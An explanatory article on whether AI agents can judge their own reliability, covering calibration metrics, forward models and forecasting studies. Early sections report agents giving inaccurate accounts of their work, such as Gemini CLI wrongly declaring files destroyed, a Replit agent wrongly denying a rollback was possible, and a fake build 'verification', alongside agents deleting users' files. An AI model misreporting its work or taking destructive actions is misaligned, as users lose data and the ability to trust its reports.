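# Can an AI system assess its own reliability?

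## What an AI system would have to know about its own reliability

When an AI system acts, its self-assessment is its own estimate of whether what it does will work, is working or has worked. Most of the systems discussed here are agents, which are programs that take actions through software tools or a robot body and observe some of the results. An agent's reliability is how often, and under what conditions, it does what it sets out to do. The conditions matter because an agent that edits text files without trouble may still fail at moving them. People who hand work to agents rarely watch every step. They read the agent's final report and use it to decide whether to check further, so a mistake in the report can do as much harm as a mistake in the work.

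Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and generates a continuation. Because the model can only produce text, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called the harness, that carries out actions. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and the harness runs it and appends the output to the text. The model then generates its next step from the longer text. This record is the model's only information about what its commands did, so if the harness leaves out an error message, the model generates its next step without any information about the error.

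### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who described himself as not a developer, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The fullest early account is the AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a copy of a WinBuzzer news story. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly answered that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It issued `mkdir`, the command that makes a folder, and then a series of moves. Gupta could not find the new folder. He asked the agent to undo its work, and it could not find the folder either.

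The agent wrote in its closing message that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that the data was gone, according to a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Gupta's published analysis attributes the loss to the Windows `move` command, which renames a file if the destination folder does not exist, so that every file took the same name and overwrote the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* accordingly lists the files as permanently deleted.

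The files were apparently on the disk all along. A copy of the Hacker News discussion, on the site frontpage, ends with a commenter quoting a later message from Gupta, who had searched more thoroughly and found them in the root of the C: drive. He added that the answers from Gemini CLI, and later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, had misled him. The quotation is second-hand, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted, but there were other reasons to doubt the first diagnosis. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help write the analysis. Readers objected that `move` stops with an error when told to move several files to a missing folder, and that `mkdir` does not normally fail without a message. One guessed that `mkdir` had created the folder, but not where the path seemed to point.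 Finding the files on the C: drive fits a wrong destination much better than it fits overwriting, though nobody in the thread established how they got there.

The agent misjudged its own work twice, in opposite directions. First it carried on as though the files had gone where it meant to send them. This was a false success, meaning a report or assumption that something happened when the state of the computer shows otherwise. Then it declared the files destroyed. The same message also contained a better answer, that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location, and explained that the agent couldn't check because its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder. Failing to find the files inside that folder was weak evidence that they no longer existed.

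A similar overly pessimistic error occurred in another case the same month. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using an agent from the company Replit when it deleted a production database. According to ITPro, the agent told him that it could not roll the database back, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

An agent's confession comes from the same running record that a person could read. A commenter on frontpage suggested testing this by writing a fake record of actions, showing it to a model as its own, and asking the model why it did those things. In that commenter's experience, the model gives reasons for things it never did. That is an anecdote, but it is enough reason not to give the words "failed silently" special authority as a first-hand account.

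### Five links between a choice and a goal

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question for the Gupta case, because parts of it did. Between an agent's decision and the thing a person wanted, there are five links:

1. Choice: the system picks an action.
2. Issue: it sends the command or starts the movement. This is the attempted action.
3. Execution: the computer or the body carries the action out.
4. Effect: the world changes in the way the system intended.
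5. Purpose: the change serves the goal.

The agent's choice was partly right, because it recognised that it could not rename its own folder and found a reasonable workaround. It did issue the commands, which are in the record. Gupta and his readers disagreed about execution, because nobody looking inside the project could tell whether `mkdir` had failed to make the folder or had made it somewhere else. Either way, the command did not have its intended effect, and the agent did not achieve its purpose. An agent could therefore have answered "did I send the command?" correctly and still have been wrong about everything Gupta cared about.

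In two other cases, the computer did what the command specified, but the command affected something other than what the agent had in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a junction, a Windows folder entry that redirects to another folder, so that a deletion aimed at one place can reach files in another. That deletion took just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

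A command can do exactly what it describes and still fail to serve its purpose. A programmer on frontpage posted part of a session in which Claude, while removing one unused function, deleted the entire source file. If asked whether the deletion had succeeded, Claude could truthfully have said yes. In its next message, Claude called the deletion a mistake without being prompted, and it restored the file from version control. It could do so largely because the programmer had instructed it to save a version after every command.

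Each piece of evidence an agent receives also applies only to particular links. When a command-line program finishes, it returns a number called the exit code, and by convention zero means success. For `mkdir`, zero means that it made a folder wherever the path led. This is evidence about execution, but it doesn't show whether the path led where the agent thought it did. To find that out, the agent has to look at the disk, which engineers call checking a postcondition. Looking at the disk cannot show whether the user wanted the folder in the first place.

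An agent can't always tell from empty output whether a command worked. The classic versions of `mkdir` print nothing when they succeed, so an empty result could mean either success or a lost error message. The programmer with the deleted source file had seen agents that received no sign that a terminal command had failed, and others that received output too truncated to use. Another commenter on frontpage described an agent that missed the output of its own passing tests, assumed they had failed, and rewrote working code several times. A third posted a session in which the agent "verified" a build by running a command that only printed the words "Built successfully", which gave no information about the build. These users' accounts show that what a model receives from its tools can mislead it about both success and failure, but they don't show how often, because they include no count of the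 sessions that went fine.

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of the five links right, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An agent that reports 95% because it is sure of its syntax is reporting its confidence in only one link, but the person reading the number will probably take it as confidence that the work achieves its purpose.

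### When the question comes, and what it is about

An agent can estimate its chances before it acts, while it is acting, or afterwards. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, put all three questions to language models on 100 software repair tasks. They define the quantity they want as the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given the information I that is available at the time. M and t stay fixed while I changes:

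- Before the attempt, the assessing agent reads the task description and the existing code. It cannot run or change anything.
- During the attempt, it gives an estimate when the working agent has used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, with the record so far in view.
- After the attempt, it reads the proposed change and explores the code with that change in place.

The assessing agent and the working agent are separate runs of the same model, so this is self-assessment in a slightly loose sense. An advantage of using the same model is that any difference between the three estimates comes from the information and the prompt, not from a difference in ability.

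An estimate of reliability made before acting can stop a bad action or send the task to a person. One made during the action can limit the damage, and one made afterwards can only lead to a repair or an honest report. In Gupta's case, the time to check was after `mkdir` and before the first move, when looking at the parent folder would have shown whether there was anywhere to put the files. WinBuzzer's story, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, describes the missing check as the core technical failure. That criticism still holds even though the files were later found, because a check would have caught a misplaced folder as well as a missing one.

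Asking about a single action also differs from asking about the system's track record. "Will this file write take effect?" concerns one event, while "How often do my file writes take effect?" concerns a base rate, which anyone who keeps a log can find by counting. A language model usually starts a session with no record of its earlier ones unless the harness supplies it, so the agent may be worse placed to answer the second question than the company that runs it. Knowing the base rate is useful, but it does not identify which writes will fail.

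### Measuring the accuracy of self-assessment

In a hypothetical set of 100 file writes, 70 take effect, so the base rate of success is 70%. Three agents each give every write a stated confidence, which is a probability of success. Agent A always gives 90%, Agent B always gives 70%, and Agent C gives 95% to each of the 70 successes and 20% to each of the 30 failures.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so about 80% of the things an agent rates at 80% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. A has neither property. B is perfectly calibrated but no more confident in its successes than in its failures. C discriminates perfectly, but its numbers are slightly off, since everything it rates at 95% succeeds and everything it rates at 20% fails.

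| Agent | Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% always | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 70% always | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% for successes, 20% for failures | about 0.014 | 0.095 | 1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Agent A misses by 0.1 on each of the 70 successes and by 0.9 on each of the 30 failures, so its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for B and 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.01375 for C. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so nearly all of A's score comes from the 30 failures.

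Expected calibration error measures only calibration. It is computed by grouping estimates by stated confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that succeeded, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A has one group with a gap of 0.20. B has one group with no gap. C has a gap of 0.05 on 70 writes and 0.20 on 30, which averages to 0.095. Anyone choosing between B and C on this measure alone would pick B, even though B's estimates do not distinguish good writes from bad ones.

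AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the share of all success-failure pairs, here 70 × 30 = 2,100, in which the success got the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A and B score 0.5 because all their pairs are ties, and C scores 1 because the success got the higher confidence in every pair.

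The practical value of calibration and discrimination depends on how people use the numbers. Suppose that checking a write costs $1, an uncaught failure costs $5, and a check always leads to a repair. Checking then saves money whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. With A's estimate of 10%, nobody checks any writes, and the 30 failures cost $150. With B's estimate of 30%, people check all 100 writes, which costs $100. With C's estimates, people check only the 30 bad writes, which costs $30. Calibration therefore saves $50 (from A to B), and discrimination saves another $70 (from B to C).

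Discrimination is also harder to add from outside than calibration. A table that converts C's 95% to 100% and its 20% to 0% would make C perfect, and one that converts A's 90% to 70% would turn A into B. No table can turn B into C, because B gives the same number to every write. B would need some fact that separates the cases, for instance that the writes outside the project folder are the ones that fail.

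A low Brier score can mislead as well. An agent that always states the base rate p scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 at a base rate of 70% and about 0.01 at 99%. So an agent whose writes nearly always work can beat C's score by repeating "99%", even if it cannot tell which one write in a hundred will fail. Brier scores from tasks of different difficulty are not comparable, and a score is of little use without its base rate.

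Real measurements look more like A than C. When Kaddour and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review finished repairs, its estimates averaged 73% against a base rate of 35%, with an expected calibration error of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. They then fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequency, and the calibration error fell to 0.01. A rising curve preserves the order of the estimates, so it cannot improve the AUROC. The correction in effect turned an agent like A into one much like B. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.50 expected from guessing.

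## Predicting from a model of the world whether an action will occur

Kaddour and colleagues collected their estimates by asking a language model for a number. Engineers who build robots and planning systems often calculate the number instead, using a model of how actions change the world. Given the current state and an action, such a model supplies the probability of each possible next state. If a system's current state is known, the system can use the model to calculate how likely its planned actions are to reach the goal. The calculation can go wrong early, because a machine does not always carry out the action its program selected.

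### The action selected and the action executed

The standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It also has a transition rule, P_S(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The transition rule always uses the action the policy picks, so in an MDP choosing an action and carrying it out are the same thing.

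Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, separate the two. Their modified-action MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy, and they call the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy:

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the two policies are equal. Suppose a wheeled robot always selects "left" at a certain junction, but its motor stalls one time in ten. The virtual policy gives "left" a probability of 1, while the empirical policy gives "left" 0.9 and "stay" 0.1. Defective actuators, physical damage and a supervisor who overrides the robot all fit the same definition. Only some learning algorithms account for the difference between the two policies, so a trained robot may not allow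 for its faulty motor.

Software agents have the same gap. When a language model writes a command, the harness packages the text, a wrapper hands it to the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), the shell parses it, the operating system passes the pieces to the target program, and that program parses them again before acting. Any of these stages can change the command. For instance, a second round of parsing can strip out quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`.

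Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens. They took 47,828 shell calls that developers' coding agents had made on Windows and, without rerunning the commands, worked out what each stage had received. About a quarter of the calls contained text vulnerable to change, such as code, escape sequences or very long arguments. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the vulnerable calls it handled. When the alteration affected backslashes, 80.7% of the calls failed silently, meaning the wrong action ran and the agent received no error.

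An agent cannot easily diagnose such a failure from its own record, which contains the command it wrote and the result but not the command the program received. Yang and colleagues applied a method that diagnoses failures from the record alone, and it attributed 95.1% of them to the language model. The path between the model and the program had caused more than half.

### How failures add up over many steps

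Small chances of failure add up over a long task. Suppose an agent writes a well-formed call with probability 0.98, a well-formed call executes as written with probability 0.95, and an executed call has its intended effect with probability 0.97. Each step then works with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.903. If twenty steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.903²⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance that all twenty work, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

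Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the wrong answer when failures share a cause, as real failures often do. Suppose that half of an agent's sessions run on well-configured machines, where each step works 99% of the time, and half on badly configured ones, where each step works 81.6% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 90.3%, but the chance of completing all twenty steps is about 82% on the good machines and 2% on the bad ones, or 42% overall. In the extreme case, where a single fault ruins either every step of a session or none of them, the chance is 90%.

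When failures are correlated, one failed step should also lower an agent's estimate of the chance that the next will succeed. If failures are independent, it should leave that estimate unchanged. In the example with two kinds of machine, a failure on the first step makes it about 95% likely that the machine is a bad one, so the estimate for the next step should fall from 90% to about 82%. Retrying is also less useful when failures come from a shared fault, because the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. When failures are independent and the agent notices them, one retry per step raises the chance of finishing all twenty steps from 13% to 83%.

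The failures that Yang and colleagues found are mostly of the shared kind. One Windows runtime cuts off a quoted argument at 8,186 units of text every time, so an agent that resends the same long command will lose the same part of it. An altered call can also spoil later calls that arrive intact, because they use its result. Repairing one fault may reveal another. On a path with two faulty stages, 38 of the 69 failures the path caused appeared only after the researchers had fixed the first stage. An agent that predicted success after fixing that stage would have been too optimistic.

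Experiments with phone-control agents found lower success rates on longer tasks, although they didn't isolate the cause. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on app tasks while injecting pop-ups, freezes and blank screens. All the agents succeeded on more than 91% of tasks with fewer than five steps, but on only about half of those with more than fifteen. Disturbances also did more harm later in a task. A single disturbance in the first five steps lowered the success rate of one agent, UI-TARS, by 3.0 percentage points, while one after step 20 lowered it by 16.4. A calculation that gives every step the same probability doesn't account for this effect of timing.

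### Forward models

To notice that an action has failed, a system needs an expectation to compare with what it observes. A forward model provides one, by predicting the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Using it to detect failure takes four steps:

1. The system keeps a copy of the command it issues.
2. The forward model uses the copy to predict what the system should observe next.
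3. The system records what it does observe.
4. It compares the two and treats a mismatch as evidence that the action failed.

The idea comes from theories of how animals control their movements. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* traces it to Johann Georg Steinbuch (1770–1818), who noticed that people cannot recognise an object, such as a spoon, when it rolls around in a hand they hold still. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described how an organism can distinguish sensations it causes from those that come from outside.

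In the modern version, which *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* calls the comparator model, the brain sends a movement plan towards the muscles and uses a copy of that plan, the efference copy, to predict the resulting sensation. If the sensation matches the prediction, the brain makes it feel weaker, which is the usual explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. According to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, the two must match in both place and time. The same comparison can show whether the body moved as intended. *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* explains that a mismatch weakens or removes the feeling of having caused the movement.

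A software agent that issues a command to create a folder might predict that the parent folder will list one more entry. It bases this prediction on a copy of the action it selected, but what it observes depends on the action the computer executed. If the action was altered along the way, the observation can therefore differ from the prediction.

A mismatch between prediction and observation is stronger evidence that an action failed when the forward model is more accurate. Suppose an action works 90% of the time, and observations differ from the model's predictions after 90% of failures and, because the model is imperfect, after 5% of successes. A mismatch then raises the probability of failure from 10% to about 67%, and a match lowers it to about 1%. With a worse model, whose predictions were wrong after 30% of successes, a mismatch would raise the probability of failure only to 25%.

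A system can also run the forward model before it acts and drop an action that looks useless. Kang and colleagues built an agent that predicts the layout of the next screen as a set of labelled boxes. If the predicted layout is nearly the same as the current one, the agent flags the action as probably ineffective. On disturbed tasks, adding this predictor to a version that could already look up past failures raised the success rate from 52.1% to 61.8%. The scores only rank the candidate actions, and Kang and colleagues don't treat them as calibrated probabilities. A known weakness of the rule is that it can flag an action that would succeed, such as a tap on a confirmation dialog, because the action changes very little on the screen.

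A forward model can have a low prediction error without having learned what actions do. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is about neural networks that compress each image into a list of numbers and predict the next list from the current list and the action. Much of the next image is predictable without the action, because moving objects tend to keep moving. A network can even reach zero prediction error by compressing every image to the same list, but its predictions are then useless. When Wang and colleagues trained models on prediction alone, planning with them worked about as well as acting at random (37% success against 30% on a navigation task, and 11% against 14% with a simulated arm).

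Training methods that prevent this collapse did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took recorded transitions, kept the starting state and the outcome fixed, and varied only the action that they fed to the model. They measured the error as

E(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

where z and z′ are the compressed images before and after, and P is the model's prediction. Some nearby actions had a lower error than the action that had really produced the outcome. When the researchers ran these alternatives in the simulator, they ended up farther from the recorded outcome. The tickling experiments had gone the other way: breaking the link between a movement and the touch it produced made the touch more surprising. A failure detector that relied on such a model could report a match even though the machine had executed the wrong action.

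The proposed remedy, action-consequence alignment, searches during training for nearby actions that the model wrongly prefers, and penalises the model if these have a lower average error than the real actions. Adding it to an existing model, SMWM, raised planning success from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of the navigation task and from 66.0% to 71.4% with the simulated arm. These figures measure how often plans reached their goals, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting failed actions.

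### Calculating the odds by simulation

A planner with a forward model can estimate its chance of success before it acts. It starts a simulation in the current state, picks an action using its policy, draws the next state at random from the transition rule, and repeats these two steps until the task ends. It runs this simulation many times. If 4,500 of 10,000 runs succeed, the estimate is 45%, with a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point.

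This calculation is part of a broader framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a machine's confidence into five factors, each of which concerns a different part of its decision-making:

- Alignment with user intent: did the system turn what the user wants into the right task?
- Model and data validity: does its model of the world match reality well enough?
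- Solver quality: is its method of finding a plan good enough for this task?
- Expected outcome assessment: if it follows the plan, are the likely results acceptable?
- Historical performance: what does experience with similar tasks suggest?

They worked out detailed calculations for solver quality and expected outcomes. For the other three, they describe the difficulties and possible approaches.

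Their running example is a doughnut delivery truck that has to cross a road network without a motorcycle gang catching it. In their illustrative scoring, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, gains 1,000 for arriving and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it. A person sets the lowest acceptable total, z*. If z* is zero, the truck has to arrive within ten steps.

The outcome assessment compares the totals from many simulated runs with z*. The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average amount by which runs exceed z*, with runs below z* counting as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall, with runs above z* counting as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

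I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run clears the threshold.

Suppose that in 60 of 100 simulated runs the truck arrives after four steps and scores 600 points, and in the other 40 the gang catches it after two steps and it scores −1,200. The UPM is 0.6 × 600 = 360 and the LPM is 0.4 × 1,200 = 480, so I_O is −120 / 840, or about −0.14. The truck usually arrives, but the score is negative because a capture loses twice as many points as an arrival earns. I_O is therefore not a probability of success. A simpler variant counts only whether each run clears the threshold. The formula then gives 2p − 1, where p is the share of successful runs. In this example the score is 0.2, which converts back to 60%.

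A low score can have more than one explanation. In one set of 10,000 runs by Israelsen and colleagues, the truck followed the best possible policy, but the gang still caught it slightly more often than it arrived, so the low score reflected a hard road network. In another case, the planner had stopped before finding a good policy, and every run scored below zero on a network where a finished policy did much better. The outcome score of −1 was a correct prediction, but a supervisor who saw nothing else might have blamed the roads. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the outcome score. They calculate it by comparing the planner's simulated rewards with those expected from a slower, trusted planner.

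Both calculations assume that the world model is correct. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, say they computed their results as if the system had understood the user perfectly and its model described the task perfectly. They draw an analogy with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, which also calculates the expected error for each position it estimates. Engineers can rely on that error figure when they have tuned the filter correctly and checked it against real data, and a planner's odds need the same kind of check.

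### Reassessing when observations depart from predictions

A forecast that was accurate at the start can go out of date while the robot is moving. Repeating the full simulation at every step would keep the forecast current but waste computing power whenever nothing had changed. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) has the robot repeat the simulation only when it sees something that was very unlikely under its model.

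They measure unlikeliness with the surprise index, which is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes less likely under the model than the one observed. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view: two craters 50%, one 24%, three 20%, four 5% and five 1%. If the robot sees three craters, the index is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If it sees four, the index is 0.01. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so seeing four craters would trigger a new assessment but seeing three would not.

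Before the task begins, the robot simulates it, stores the predicted distribution for each time step, and reports its confidence. At each step of the real task, it computes a surprise index for each feature it monitors. If the lowest index falls below the threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, replaces the stored predictions, and reports its new confidence.

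Conlon and colleagues simulated a robot making a delivery to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust zones made its movements less predictable. They compared a robot that picked a destination at random, one that assessed its confidence once at the start, and one that reassessed when something unexpected happened. Each robot made 100 attempts with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved at step 10 and the robot was not told. With fixed obstacles, the two self-assessing robots delivered equally well, and both beat the random one. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a second experiment, its confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

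The set-up favoured the method in two ways. The robot's model had exactly the right rules for how the world responds to movement, and lacked only the new positions of the obstacles. The surprise index also tracked craters and dust, the things that changed. The results are good evidence that a robot can detect an outdated map and recover from it. Recovery would be harder for a robot with the wrong rules, because after a surprise it would run its new simulation with the same faulty model.

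### When the model is wrong or the screen leaves something out

Running more simulations doesn't correct a wrong model. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. Suppose the truck's model is still based on chases and puts the risk of capture at 5%, while ambushes have raised the real risk to 40%. The truck will then report a 95% chance of arriving, and 10,000 simulated runs will give that figure a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. This margin covers only random variation between runs, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the delivery.

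A model can also fail because its input leaves out a fact that decides the result. For example, if the next action on a phone is to paste into an empty text box, the result depends on the clipboard, which isn't visible. Researchers call this state aliasing, meaning that two different states of the world look the same. *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin et al., 2026) presents a test for it, built from real Android apps, with 800 pairs of cases that involve moved files, clipboards, ordered lists and timers. Within each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but different earlier actions lead to different results.

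A deterministic model gives the same prediction for identical inputs, so it cannot be right about both cases in a pair with the same inputs but different results. Neither a larger model nor more training data would change this. All three screen-prediction models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 0% on such pairs when they had only the current screen and action. The models also did badly for other reasons, since they were right in only 3% to 15% of individual cases, whereas always predicting the same one of the two results would have been right in half.

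A model that sees only the screen can do no better than split its probability between the two results. It would then be well calibrated but unable to tell the cases apart, like Agent B, the hypothetical agent that gave every file write 70%. To do better, it needs information about the past, and Liu and colleagues tried several ways of supplying it.

| What the model received | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B | MobileWorld-TEXT-8B |
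|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full history added | 15.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| State inferred from an agent's notes (best method) | 35.4% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| State inferred by a specially trained model | 77.4% | 76.1% | 59.6% |
| True state | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

*Share of pairs in which both predictions were right.*

The history contained the facts the models needed, so the low scores in the second row come from failing to use them. In one check, Liu and colleagues used histories in which an operation succeeded on one object and was cancelled on another. Even when an agent's notes recorded both outcomes correctly, the system often inferred the wrong current state for the object in question. The last row shows a separate weakness: the models still got between 11% and 30% of pairs wrong when they had the true state.

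Giving the inferred state to two working phone agents raised their success on 116 ordinary tasks by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, or two to three extra tasks each. These gains are much smaller than might be expected from the table. Hidden state is only one of many reasons why such tasks fail.

### Checking a command before running it

Some failures can be predicted without simulation. A command cannot work as written if the program it names isn't installed, or if it uses an option that the installed version lacks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker that looks for such problems before a command runs. It uses the shell to check the command's syntax, looks for the program on the computer, and compares each option with those in the program's help text. An invalid option often produces an error message, but it can also make a program do something slightly different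 from what the agent intended. Checking beforehand prevents this kind of silent failure.

On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and installation checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the options check, which failed to find some real options in the help text. Stopping the checker from flagging one ambiguous type of option cut the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands.

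Four-fifths of the commands in this benchmark were invalid by design, a much larger share than a competent agent would write. Althoubi also tested 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. If 2% of commands were invalid, matching the rate of badly formed calls in the earlier example, 1,000 commands would include 20 invalid ones. The full checker would catch about 19 of them but also flag 98 valid commands, so only about one in six flagged commands would be invalid. Althoubi's proposed design suits these conditions because the syntax and installation checks block a command, while a suspicious option only produces a warning.

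The way an agent describes an edit to a file has an even larger effect on silent failure. An agent can identify the text to replace by line number or by quoting it. Althoubi tested both methods on 640 edits to Python files. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly never landed in the wrong place, because the editing tool rejected them if it couldn't find the text. A more flexible tool, which accepts close matches but rejects ambiguous ones, made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also rejected many good edits. On files that had changed, it applied 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for a tool that accepted close matches more freely.

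These checks establish that an action is possible as written, but not that it is the right action. A valid command to create a folder in the wrong place or delete the wrong directory would pass. The checks also rely on the computer running exactly the text they approved, and Yang and colleagues found that it often doesn't for the vulnerable kinds of command. Their tool, Intact, addresses this later part of the path by delivering a command in a form that the faulty stage can't alter, for example by putting the text in a file for the shell to read. If no such form exists, Intact rejects the command. It recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which the path had changed a call.

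## Asking a language model for its chance of success

Planning systems calculate their odds of success by running a model of the world many times. A quicker way to get odds from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number might be informative or might only imitate the way confident people write. Researchers test this by comparing many such forecasts with what happened.

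### From knowing an answer to completing a task

The early work used questions instead of tasks. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic's models of the time, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured two probabilities:

- P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The model answers a question and then sees its answer again with the options "True" and "False". The researchers read off how much probability it gives to "True".
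- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers.

The models needed extra training to produce P(IK). The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know" to the training data. They trained an extra output on the model to predict the label. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. P(IK) also changed when the model was given new information. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

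The forecasts were worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. When the model was trained only on trivia, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.62 for school mathematics. Calibration was often poor on new tasks too, mostly because the forecasts were too low. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right, so a small part of the signal was specific to the model.

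Kaddour and colleagues adapted P(IK) to agents. They define P(IS), short for "I succeed", as the probability that an agent completes a task given the information available at the time. Fixing a bug, for example, takes a series of file edits, commands and test runs, so P(IS) depends on the harness and the computer as well as the model's knowledge.

A model's chance of success also depends on whether anyone could do the task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Every agent should put its chance of success at zero. A stronger agent might help with a hard task, but here the right response is to tell the user that the records don't exist. A low percentage alone doesn't show whether a task is hard or impossible.

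### Forecasts before any work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers showed each model a task, asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the task in one attempt, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the task in a separate session.

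Every model forecast more successes than it achieved. Most still discriminated better than chance between the tasks they would solve and those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't reliably better forecasters. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

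Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning for this test. Otherwise, a model could solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success, and the estimate would no longer be a forecast. The result therefore describes quick estimates made without step-by-step reasoning, but models in ordinary use often have time to reason.

### Forecasts with money at stake

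In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and declining was free. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in the model's context, so later forecasts could draw on earlier results.

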